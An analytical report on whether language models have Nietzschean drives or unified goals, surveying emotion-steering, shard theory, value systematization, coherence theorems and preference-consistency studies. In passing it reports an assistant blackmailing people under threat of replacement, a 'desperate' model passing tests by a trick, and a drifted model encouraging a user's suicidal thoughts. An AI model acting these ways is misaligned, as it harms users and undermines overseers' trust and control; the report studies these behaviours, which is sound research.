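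These results show that something like affect can change what a model prefers and does. They don't show a drive, because the researchers supplied the affect themselves, just as society attached fear to the drives of Nietzsche's criminal. The unsteered runs come closer to showing one. In one run, the activity for "desperate" rose as the model's programs kept failing and dropped when a trick passed the tests. An affect that registers how well an activity is going would behave like this. But the same direction also becomes active when a user mentions an eviction notice. One human feeling can serve many drives, so this doesn't settle whether the model has a drive. We still lack evidence of a lasting disposition in the model that regularly arouses the feeling and acts through it.

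### No body and many characters

A language model has no heartbeat or hormones for an emotion to change, and it doesn't need food. Its emotions, if that is the word, also don't seem to last as human ones do. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions they identified in a model mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. They looked for a signal that tracked a speaker's mood throughout a conversation and found no convincing one. They caution that a model may still keep track of a mood without representing it constantly, because it can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to.

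The nearest thing to a growing need appeared in a long programming session. The activity for "desperate" rose when the model registered that it had used 501,000 tokens, the units of text that count toward its limit. This rise depended on reading a number, whereas a person gets hungry without looking at a clock. A person's drives also make him do things that nobody asked for, while today's models seldom start acting unprompted. Shkolnikov points out that the software around a model usually determines when it starts, what it pursues and when it stops.

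It is also hard to say whose drives they would be. A person has one set of drives, even if they conflict, but a single network can play the assistant, a pirate or a grieving widow. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it uses the same emotion directions for all of these characters and for the user. They compare the model to a novelist and the assistant to one of the characters. A novelist can write about a jealous man without being jealous, but the assistant's desperation still tells us something about the model, because the model acts through the character it plays. It can send emails as the assistant, and it is more likely to cheat when the assistant it is playing is desperate.

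The character is not fixed either. Lu and colleagues found that models can drift away from the assistant during a conversation, especially when users are emotionally vulnerable or press the model to reflect on its own workings. In one simulated conversation, a model drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's thoughts of suicide. They could prevent this by keeping the model's activity within its normal range on the main scale. People also behave differently in different company, but they keep the same hunger and history. A model that drifts into another character keeps its weights, and so all its learned heuristics, but different ones may become active. If a language model has drives, they could belong to its weights, which last, or to its character, which may not, and Nietzsche never had to make this distinction for people.

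### Nietzsche among the machines

Several writers have applied Nietzsche to AI, but they mostly use his attack on the "I" rather than his psychology of drives. *Nietzschean Language Models and Philosophical Chatbots* (2024) uses his remarks on the "seduction of grammar" to question whether an algorithm can be an agent. An essay on artificial will from the publisher Urbanomic argues from the will to power that any intelligent system with goals must use certain means to reach them. It addresses what all goals have in common rather than how one system's many dispositions fit together. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) takes its theory of the mind's parts from Freud instead. It compares training in helpfulness and honesty to a superego, but allows that AI may lack the biological drives of the id.

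*The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) makes the most detailed use of Nietzsche, in discussing an earlier experiment with the same blackmailing assistant. Costa argues that researchers who say "the model wants" something are adding a doer to the deed, as people do when they separate lightning from its flash. On this view, the model produces blackmail because it is the continuation that best fits the test's emails, which are full of betrayals, and nobody is scheming. Costa adds that models also blackmailed without a threat of replacement, when only their goals conflicted with the company's, which counts against an instinct for self-preservation.

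The scenario can't be the whole explanation, because Sofroniew and colleagues kept it the same and varied the rate of blackmail between 0 and 72 percent by changing the model's internal activity. Costa could correctly reply that they had only made some continuations more probable and others less so. But a disposition in a network would also work by changing the probabilities of outputs, so this reply doesn't show that the network has no dispositions.

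Costa ends with Nietzsche's idea that there are relations of force and no center. Nietzsche went further and described the forces in a person as lasting drives. Someone can therefore accept everything Costa says about grammar and still ask which lasting dispositions a network has. The maze network is a simple case. Few people would say it has an "I", but it tends to go to the top right, and researchers can strengthen that tendency without changing its tendency to go to the cheese.

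## Should one goal be expected to take over a network's many heuristics?

The maze network heads for cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, and its training never required it to choose between them. Some AI researchers expect that more capable networks, once they can plan and examine their own tendencies, will instead come to pursue a single goal or a few very general ones.

### A planner that studies the heuristics

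The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis gives the most detailed argument that one goal should take over in *Value Formation*. He starts with a network that has only heuristics, which together earn perhaps half of the possible reward. One circuit detects cats and another detects mice, and at first they share no information. But a cat nearby changes the odds of finding a mouse, so the network predicts better if it combines what its circuits have learned. Training therefore builds a shared model of the world.

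The heuristics also conflict, so something has to determine which one acts. Ruthenis supposes that each has an activation strength and that these strengths needn't be on the same scale. If one heuristic's strength ranges from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, the first loses whenever they conflict.

In a complicated world, fixed responses aren't enough, and training eventually produces a planner, a general procedure that uses the world model to work out which actions would bring about a desired state. Ruthenis thinks training wouldn't simply aim the planner at whatever earns reward, partly because the world model may not represent what earns reward, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Also, much of what the network has learned exists only as tendencies to act, which the planner can't access. A planner that bypassed the heuristics would lose all of that knowledge, and training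 wouldn't favor this because it makes only small changes that help right away.

At first, the heuristics steer the planner. Ruthenis sees the same thing in people: pain makes them think only about stopping it, fear keeps certain plans from occurring to them, and a sudden threat makes them step back whatever they had planned. Meanwhile, the planner tracks when each heuristic becomes active, simulates other situations that might activate it, and infers what goal it serves.

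The planner then merges these goals into more general ones, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation. His example is a vain man who grew up rich and likes expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection, the man concludes that he really values high status. He still loves the cars and pillows, but he would now happily exchange them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. When two goals conflict, the planner can break one down and rebuild it. For example, someone who smokes to relax and feel cool, but also cares about his health, might switch to a stylish fidget toy.

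Ruthenis doesn't claim that this always ends in a single goal. A person's taste in fruit may never have anything to do with his views on the Oxford comma. The outcome also depends on the order of events. Someone who learns to love spiders from pictures, and only later discovers that they frighten him up close, may decide he likes them from a distance. If he had met live spiders from the start, he might have concluded they were neat but too creepy to like. Heuristics that act on thinking itself, such as a refusal to follow any reasoning that ends in hating one's friends, can stop the merging altogether.

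### Why would the planner take over?

In the discussion of Ruthenis's post, a critic who thinks in terms of shards asked why the heuristics would ever stop steering the planner. The critic suspected that planning develops from machinery the heuristics already share, in which case planning would make each heuristic more effective without putting anything in control of them. Nietzsche would probably have agreed, since he calls the intellect the blind instrument of a drive.

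Ruthenis argued that training shifts control from the heuristics to a general goal because general goals work in more places. A man may have an urge to be on guard when he hears crunching sounds in a forest at night. If he realizes that the point is to avoid an ambush, he can also watch for movement in the grass, choose a quiet place to camp, and teach all this to his child. Likewise, if a network's surroundings changed, its old heuristics might no longer earn reward, but a network with one general goal could work out new ones.

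This shows that such a network would do well, but not that training would find it. Ruthenis says that no series of small improvements leads straight to a network that aims at reward. His argument therefore works only if training gives the planner a standing task of working out what its heuristics are collectively for and pursuing that above everything else. He later moved away from this view, calling it plausible but highly convoluted in a comment on *Value systematization*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He asked why a mind that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W just because W is a simple summary of them. He thought it would use W as a shortcut and occasionally check it against X, Y and Z. He now thinks that people drift toward abstract values because they forget that these were only shortcuts, and that an ideal agent wouldn't forget.

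### Trading many values for a simpler one

Ngo thinks a mind could have good reason to switch from many heuristics to one goal. He defines value systematization as learning to represent one's earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they began treating Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. The closest thing Ngo finds in neural networks is grokking, in which a network that fitted its training data long before suddenly gets much better at new cases after further training. The usual explanation is that training favors simple solutions.

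Ngo's clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and ends up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. He may once have valued honesty for its own sake, but now he lies whenever lying does more good. Few people go this far, because they also want to keep the values they have. Ngo calls this conservatism, and thinks that how a mind's values change depends on how it weighs conservatism against simplicity.

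An AI might first learn to value obedience, honesty, curiosity, and access to tools and resources. Ngo expects it to behave acceptably at this stage, because extreme misconduct would conflict with several of these values. But it might then come to see curiosity, tools and resources as examples of gaining power over the world. Systematization isn't always bad, because the AI might instead combine obedience with human morality into the goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

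In reply to Ruthenis, Ngo argues that separate values often don't determine what to do when they conflict. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people toward one, but wrong to push a man in front of the trolley. They also think that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. They can keep all three opinions, but then they have no principled answer to new cases. Another commenter pointed out that a mind can add exceptions, as chess experts do when their rules become finer and harder to state. That works for familiar conflicts, but a list of exceptions gives little guidance in a situation unlike any before it.

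Ngo mentions several reasons why AIs might systematize less than people. Artificial networks are less limited in size than brains, so they have less need for simplicity. Even people seldom feel an urge to systematize their taste in food. Values can also become narrower. An AI that has learned to acquire resources may end up valuing only money if it then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource.

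Values that stay tied to particular contexts are the hardest cases for both Ruthenis and Ngo. If one heuristic is active only when a model writes poetry and another only when it checks invoices, they never conflict, and both could last indefinitely. This becomes less likely as people give a model longer and more varied tasks, because heuristics that used to be active separately will then be active together.

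### Paying to go in a circle

The remaining argument for unification is that inconsistent agents lose things they value. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It has A and $10. It pays $1 to exchange A for C, another $1 to exchange C for B, and another $1 to get A back. It now has A again, but only $7. Two more rounds leave it with $1. Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a version in which only the last trade in each round costs anything, which still drains the agent eventually. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the same point with pizza toppings.

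A group of heuristics can have circular preferences even if none of its members does. Suppose one heuristic ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the network always goes with the majority, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this about elections in the eighteenth century. The circle disappears if a single heuristic always decides, or if each heuristic gives every option a fixed score and the network chooses the option with the highest total. So the network needs consistent preferences to avoid the pump, but it doesn't need one heuristic to rule the others.

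Writers on AI risk often go further and say there are theorems proving that an agent must maximize expected utility or else lose out in this way. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked up the theorems and found that none of them says this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, says that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

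- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

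The theorem isn't about losing money. Another cited result, the Complete Class Theorem, is about strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither without being indifferent, since adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't settle the choice. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A person with such a gap can lose money. Suppose he can take the egg and a dollar now, or wait and choose between the album and the egg alone. He waits, since he doesn't prefer the egg and a dollar to the album. He then picks the egg, since he doesn't prefer the album to the egg, and ends up with a dollar less than he could have had.

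But he can avoid this by never taking anything he likes less than something he has already turned down. After passing up the egg and a dollar, he takes the album. Thornley shows that this policy never makes such a person act against his preferences, provided his preferences aren't circular and he knows which offers are coming. This is because he wouldn't have turned something down if everything still available were worse. The policy works less well for an agent with circular preferences. It would stop the agent in the first example after one trade, when it had C and $9, but only by making it refuse to exchange C for B, which it prefers.

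A reader on another forum objected to *There are no coherence theorems*, saying that the theorems are real and that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness and against other versions of the argument. The complaint about the title is fair, since people dispute only what the theorems imply. But Thornley only has to show that the money pump gives little reason to rule out preferential gaps in advanced AIs, not that these AIs will have them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports his view. It cites a formal rule by Petersen that protects agents with incomplete preferences, and Bales's argument that behaving like an expected utility maximizer can have substantial drawbacks and only limited benefits.

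Training may push models toward complete preferences. Developers often ask people to choose between two answers without letting them say the two can't be compared, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats as a basic flaw. A model trained on such choices sees few examples of leaving a comparison open. But complete and consistent preferences needn't amount to one simple goal. An agent could value two hundred unrelated things at fixed exchange rates, and nobody could take its money through a cycle of trades.

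### Which values would survive?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that even if something does push a capable network to settle its internal conflicts, nobody could predict how it would settle them. His criticism of shard theory responded to Alex Turner's proposal to train an AI to value diamonds by rewarding it for dealing with them. Soares argues that if all the tasks are about diamonds, the result is a rather stupid robot that moves toward diamonds. If the tasks are hard enough to require thought, training will also reward goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the shards that seem to concern diamonds may be about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond.

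Once the AI can reflect, it has to work out what to do with this mixture. Soares points out that many people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, though they could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this about himself might decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about those in front of him. People don't always side with their stronger feeling when they reflect. A man may loudly enjoy mocking his opponents and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet stop once he thinks it over.

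Nietzsche's psychology can explain how the faint unease could win, since a weak drive can prevail by arousing shame. Soares's criticism is therefore a strong objection to predicting an AI's later values from the present strength of its shards. It is weaker evidence that one goal will take over, because an AI that resolves its conflicts unpredictably might resolve them by compromise. Soares expects the first advanced AIs to be a mess inside, though he thinks people will still be able to roughly describe a very capable one as pursuing some objective.

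### A bargain without a ruler

Ngo has since explored this possibility in *Coalitional agency*, which treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests. A drive to systematize bargains with the agent's existing goals. A goal that gained influence early may keep some of it after other goals have become much more sophisticated, as childhood goals still influence adults. On this view, an AI ends up with one extremely simple goal only if the drive to systematize has overwhelming bargaining power.

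A bargain can also reach divisions that a single goal made by adding up the parties' interests would never favor. In an example adapted from Ngo, Alice and Bob each want as much as possible of ten cakes, and every cake counts the same. If their joint goal gives Alice's cakes a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4, giving all ten to Alice scores 6, whereas an even split scores only 5. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so an even split ranks no higher than giving all the cakes to Bob. Alice and Bob could easily agree on an even split, but no choice of weights ranks it above every other division. The problem is smaller if each additional cake matters less to them, as it usually would.

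Ngo admits that the coalitional view is speculative. It assumes that subagents have some awareness of their situation, which is hard to believe of a simple heuristic and comes close to treating parts of a mind as small people. It is also unclear why an AI would keep agreements among its earlier goals once it had outgrown those goals. Ngo suggests that an agent might honor its past commitments so that its future self will honor its present ones.

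Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, need much less. They define a subagent as a set of probabilities for outcomes, higher for those it favors. To combine two subagents with equal weight, they multiply the two probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to sum to 1. A subagent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. They chose the logarithm because language models are trained to maximize the log probability of the actual next word.

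In this made-up case, the two subagents favor the same outcome but differ about the others.

| | Work | Rest | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subagent | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| The other subagent | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Combined | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Each subagent's welfare rises from −0.54 on its own to −0.51 in the combination. Both favor work, and the combination favors it more strongly than either does alone. Averaging their probabilities would have left work at 80 percent and lowered both welfare scores to −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off.

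They also prove that two subagents can't both gain if there are only two possible outcomes. If one gives work a probability of 80 percent and the other gives it 60 percent, the combination gives it about 71 percent, which suits the second subagent but not the first. With three or more outcomes, mutual gain is possible, but some sets of subagents can't all benefit whatever their weights. Even when a subagent gains, a smaller subagent within it may lose.

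These results show that a bargain without a ruler can be stable in principle, but not that real networks contain one. Any set of probabilities can be divided into any number of different subagents, so finding such a division isn't evidence that the network has those parts. As Lee and colleagues say, their subagents needn't correspond to any mechanism inside a model.

### Four Nietzschean outcomes

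In Nietzsche's terms, a network's heuristics could end up in four ways. One heuristic could rule by blocking the others or by enlisting them. The heuristics could also reach a bargain with no ruler, or remain in disorder. None of these researchers makes the comparison with Nietzsche; it is this report's own.

Value compilation is closer to a ruling drive absorbing the others than to one enlisting them, though the two look alike at first. The sophisticated seducer's curiosity was enlisted but kept its own standards. The vain man's taste for cars has no such independence, since he would give them up for anything else that brought him status. His old goals have become mere means, so they can add little to the goal that replaced them.

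The utilitarian who gives up honesty is harder to classify. If he still feels reluctant to lie but overrides the feeling each time, he is repressing it, and his honesty might return when he is tired or among old friends. If the reluctance has gone, it can't return. Ngo says only that systematization can leave some shards with almost no power, which fits either case. The difference matters to a developer because the weakened shard could be the one that keeps an AI honest, or one the developer hoped was gone.

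The coherence arguments count only against disorder that leads to bad trades, so they don't predict any one of the four outcomes. Nietzsche's Socrates, with reason tyrannizing over his appetites, might have had consistent preferences. Thornley's reply allows a bargain in which the agent never ranks some of its options. Soares's argument suggests disorder at first, followed by a settlement of an unpredictable kind. If heuristics stay in separate contexts, the network has neither a ruler nor much of a bargain, though it may work well enough until a new task brings them together.

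Nietzsche adds that integration is rare and can fail, even in people as effective as Socrates. So a network's skill at long and difficult tasks doesn't prove that its heuristics serve one goal. Ruthenis and Ngo allow for incomplete unification, but they say less about a unity that holds only while one disposition keeps another from acting.

Nietzsche gives no reason why training should favor one outcome over another. He thinks drives form an order because each of them craves mastery. Heuristics have no such craving, and training can weaken even the strongest one when it lowers reward. Nietzsche also doesn't describe anything like a network's bias toward simple solutions. His view that integration is rare comes from observing people, whose drives depend on chance experiences, whereas developers choose most of what a network trains on.

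That choice may matter more than any general tendency of minds to unify. If training often activates two heuristics at once and rewards only one way of settling the conflict, the network will probably learn to settle it that way. But if the two are never active together in training, the reward doesn't train the network to reconcile them, and the conflict may first appear when people are already using it.

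## How unified are the goals of the models tested so far?

Researchers can test how unified a model's goals are without knowing which heuristics it has learned. They can ask it to choose between outcomes and check whether one ranking fits all its choices, or give it the same task many times and check whether it fails in the same way each time. They can also train one bad habit into it and see how much of its other behavior changes. So far, they have found that models' choices are fairly consistent, but have found little evidence that any single goal directs what models do.

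### Fitting a model's choices to one scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

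They then looked for a scale of utility that would explain the answers. A model may answer the same question differently from one time to the next, so each outcome x has an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that for some model, saving a sick child has an average utility of 2, getting a parrot has 1, and both variances are 0.5. The difference between the averages is 1 and the square root is also 1. Since Φ(1) is 0.84, the model should choose the child 84 percent of the time. If both variances were 2, the square root would be 2 and the probability would fall to 69 percent.

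Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted scale predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, which would expose a model to a money pump. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 percent.

The scale also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time, which is much better than guessing but leaves many answers unpredicted. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

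### Changing the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same countries but added a "no preference" option. GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. When they removed the option, a ranking of countries reappeared. A forced choice can therefore produce a ranking among things that a model would otherwise treat as equal, and it can't detect the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. But GPT-4o may have chosen "no preference" only because training had taught it that this is the proper answer. Mazeika and colleagues had pointed out that the model might deny such preferences if asked outright.

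Their own checks of wording went better. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation, rephrased the request, relabeled the options or buried the question in long software logs. But Khan and colleagues tested five models on an opinion survey and found that merely reversing the list of answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the results by more than the typical difference between countries. Paraphrasing a question seems to affect models' responses less than changing the answers they may give.

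The order of the options also affects what models choose. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. They interpret this as indifference when a model is forced to choose, because counting such cases as ties made the scale fit the other choices better. This is plausible when two outcomes appeal to a model equally, but less plausible as a general explanation when order decides most of a model's choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments in which models chose between texts written by people and by AI. Across 27 runs, the share of choices that depended on order alone ranged from 8 to 84 percent, with a median of 40 percent.

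*CCD-Bench* (2025) reports that when 17 models chose among ten answers to cultural dilemmas, the order of the answers had a negligible effect on their choices. However, it pooled the choices across models, so one model's habit of picking early answers could have canceled out another's habit of picking late ones.

### Improving one of the options

A person who would rather have a week's holiday than a new coat should also prefer two weeks' holiday to the coat. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models for this kind of consistency in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. For each outcome and statement, a model passes if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. Win rates of 10,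 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent would pass, but the model would fail if the fifth rate were 45, because that is lower than the fourth.

On average, models passed only 59.5 percent of the time. The failures don't mean that they couldn't tell which version was better, because when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. The best result was 80.1 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, meaning that it wrote out its thinking before answering. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 allow a comparison of size with reasoning:

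| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every version more consistent, but the largest version was never the most consistent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that Mazeika and colleagues overstated how coherent models are, and they doubt that coherence increases with size. Their doubt about size rests mainly on one family of models. The test is also very strict, since one changed answer out of 20 can turn a pass into a failure. On average, a curve that never reversed direction accounted for 93 percent of the variation in win rates, so the models did have rough rankings, with many small reversals.

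The reversals were more common on some subjects than others. Without reasoning, models passed 68 percent of the time on outcomes about saving lives and species, but only 38 percent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the texts they learned from. If so, a model's goals may be fairly unified on one subject and divided on another.

### One ranking or several?

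Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as random variation around one ranking, but the inconsistency could also come from a model switching between several rankings. The three heuristics described earlier rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If a model follows one of them at random each time, it will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Independent random variation around a single ranking can't produce this, because if A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C just as often, A must beat C at least two-thirds of the time. Here A beats C only one-third of the time.

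Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such patterns in seven open models by asking about jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and whom a runaway car should hit. In nearly every case, the inconsistencies were too large for one ranking with random variation to explain, and controlling for wording and order didn't remove them. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

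Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which a language model first picks one of up to five rankings, each with its own fixed probability, and then chooses by that ranking with some randomness. This often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. They call the result a "parliament of thoughts", but they claim only that language models behave as if they had several rankings, not that anyone has found these rankings inside the models.

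On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, which favored protecting children and pregnant women, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five. But Gemma 4 31B needed about three for the jokes, so unity on one subject again didn't carry over to another.

However, the number of rankings isn't a count of goals. When ordering 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in some of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. This is persistent confusion about Denver rather than evidence of a second goal. Conflicts over whom to save could also come from confusion. If the rankings did express something like drives, the model would resemble Creasy's case of anarchy, because no single ranking consistently determines its answers.

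### When values collide

Other researchers have named the values in advance and set them against each other. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared how ten models ranked ten values on an abstract questionnaire with how they ranked them in concrete dilemmas. On average, 7.8 of the ten models shifted a given value in the same direction, and all ten did so for tradition and benevolence. More practical and personal values generally ranked higher in the dilemmas, while abstract ones ranked lower.

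This instability differs from a preference for the letter "A". The models shifted together, so the change was hardly random. It suggests that their priorities depend on the situation in a regular way, as one would expect of shards. People also endorse fairness on a questionnaire and then favor a friend.

Models seem less consistent when choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on 960 prompts each, varying the delay, reward size, order, labels and context, and describes the models as extremely patient but unstable.

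*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) provides some evidence from inside the models. It measured how strongly a model's internal activity favored one of two conflicting values over the other. In five models, these measurements helped predict which value would win in pairs the researchers hadn't used to build the measurements. This would be hard to explain if each conflict had its own rule. But the predictions failed for some pairs, especially those with values that appeared in few of the conflicts, so each model's ranking of values is only partly consistent across conflicts.

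*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that models have structured priorities that depend on how researchers elicit them. It also notes that most studies compare values of the same kind, such as honesty and kindness. Safety researchers worry about cases where a model can keep its assigned goal only by doing harm. A model's ranking of honesty and kindness may be a poor predictor of what it would do in those cases.

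### Choosing an outcome and working for it

In most of these experiments, a model's choice had no consequences for it, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out whichever task they chose. Given a short and a long version of a task, models usually chose the short one more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of writing. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Almost all of them preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract reflection they produce when free to write about anything.

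These preferences resemble drives more than a ranking of world events does, because each is a lasting disposition toward or against a kind of activity. Wang and colleagues argue that many of them don't follow from what developers train for. Developers want models that will happily do tedious tasks, for example, such as sorting words. The experiments don't, however, show one preference organizing the rest. A model can dislike tedium and like abstract reflection without either preference ruling the other.

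More capable models were more consistent. Across the 20 models, the correlation between capability and circular preferences about questions was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly tended to choose options by their position. For tasks taken from real occupations, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in 13 models. Wang and colleagues reply that circular choices make a model incoherent whatever causes them. They are right, but learning to ignore the order of two options unifies a model much less than acquiring a common goal would. The most capable models they tested, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent still.

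*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives the best evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently without the ranking governing what it does. Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as policies or saving lives in different countries. For each model and subject, they fitted a single scale like Mazeika's, which predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking.

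A panel of other language models, which couldn't see what the sponsor had offered, compared the results. It preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tested models could have done better, because when Zhou and Ackerman stressed how important it was to do well, the panel preferred the resulting work 76.8 percent of the time.

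The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore it altogether. Their work got worse when the sponsor offered to fund something harmful, and the panel preferred that work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. A model's disposition against harm, which developers deliberately train, may therefore influence its conduct more than its ranking of countries or policies does.

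In this experiment, the models' rankings of outcomes described what they would pick but had no detectable effect on how well they worked. If a model's top-ranked outcome were its ruling goal, the model should have used its writing skill to serve that outcome when it had the chance, as the seducer's taste serves his sex drive.

Preferences can be consistent without coming from something that has a goal. Suppose a table lists 500 outcomes with a score for each, and the rule is always to pick the higher score. This settles all 124,750 possible pairs, and the choices never run in a circle and fit one scale perfectly. Yet the table has no goal and does nothing to bring any outcome about. So we should expect a high score on Mazeika's test from a mind with one ruling goal, but also from much simpler things.

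A model can choose consistently and still be inwardly divided, as Nietzsche's Socrates was, and a ruling drive can survive a lapse like the smoker's, so consistency alone doesn't show whether a goal rules. Researchers need to see how the goal affects the rest of the model's behavior, and whether that effect persists under pressure.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a capable model pursued the wrong goal, its failures should all lean the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

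error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has a bias of 2, so its error is 4 + 0 and its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average. Its error is 0 + 4, and its incoherence is 1. If a model alternates between 10 and 14, the average is 12, the error is 4 + 4, and the incoherence is 0.5. (For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a version of the formula for probabilities.)

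Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because even among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent, though about as accurate.

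Model size had mixed effects on incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger ones made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the right goal than at pursuing it consistently.

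A model can become more reliable even as its incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, increases. If scaling up a model reduces its squared bias from 4 to 0.5 and its variance from 4 to 1, its error falls from 8 to 1.5, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Averaging several attempts can reduce both error and incoherence. With four attempts, a variance of 4 becomes 1, and if the squared bias is still 4, incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But a model that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with other attempts.

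Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are good evidence against assuming that long reasoning makes a model's conduct more unified, but weaker evidence about goals, because bias needn't come from a goal. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief. Variance could come from competing heuristics or just from the randomness with which models choose words.

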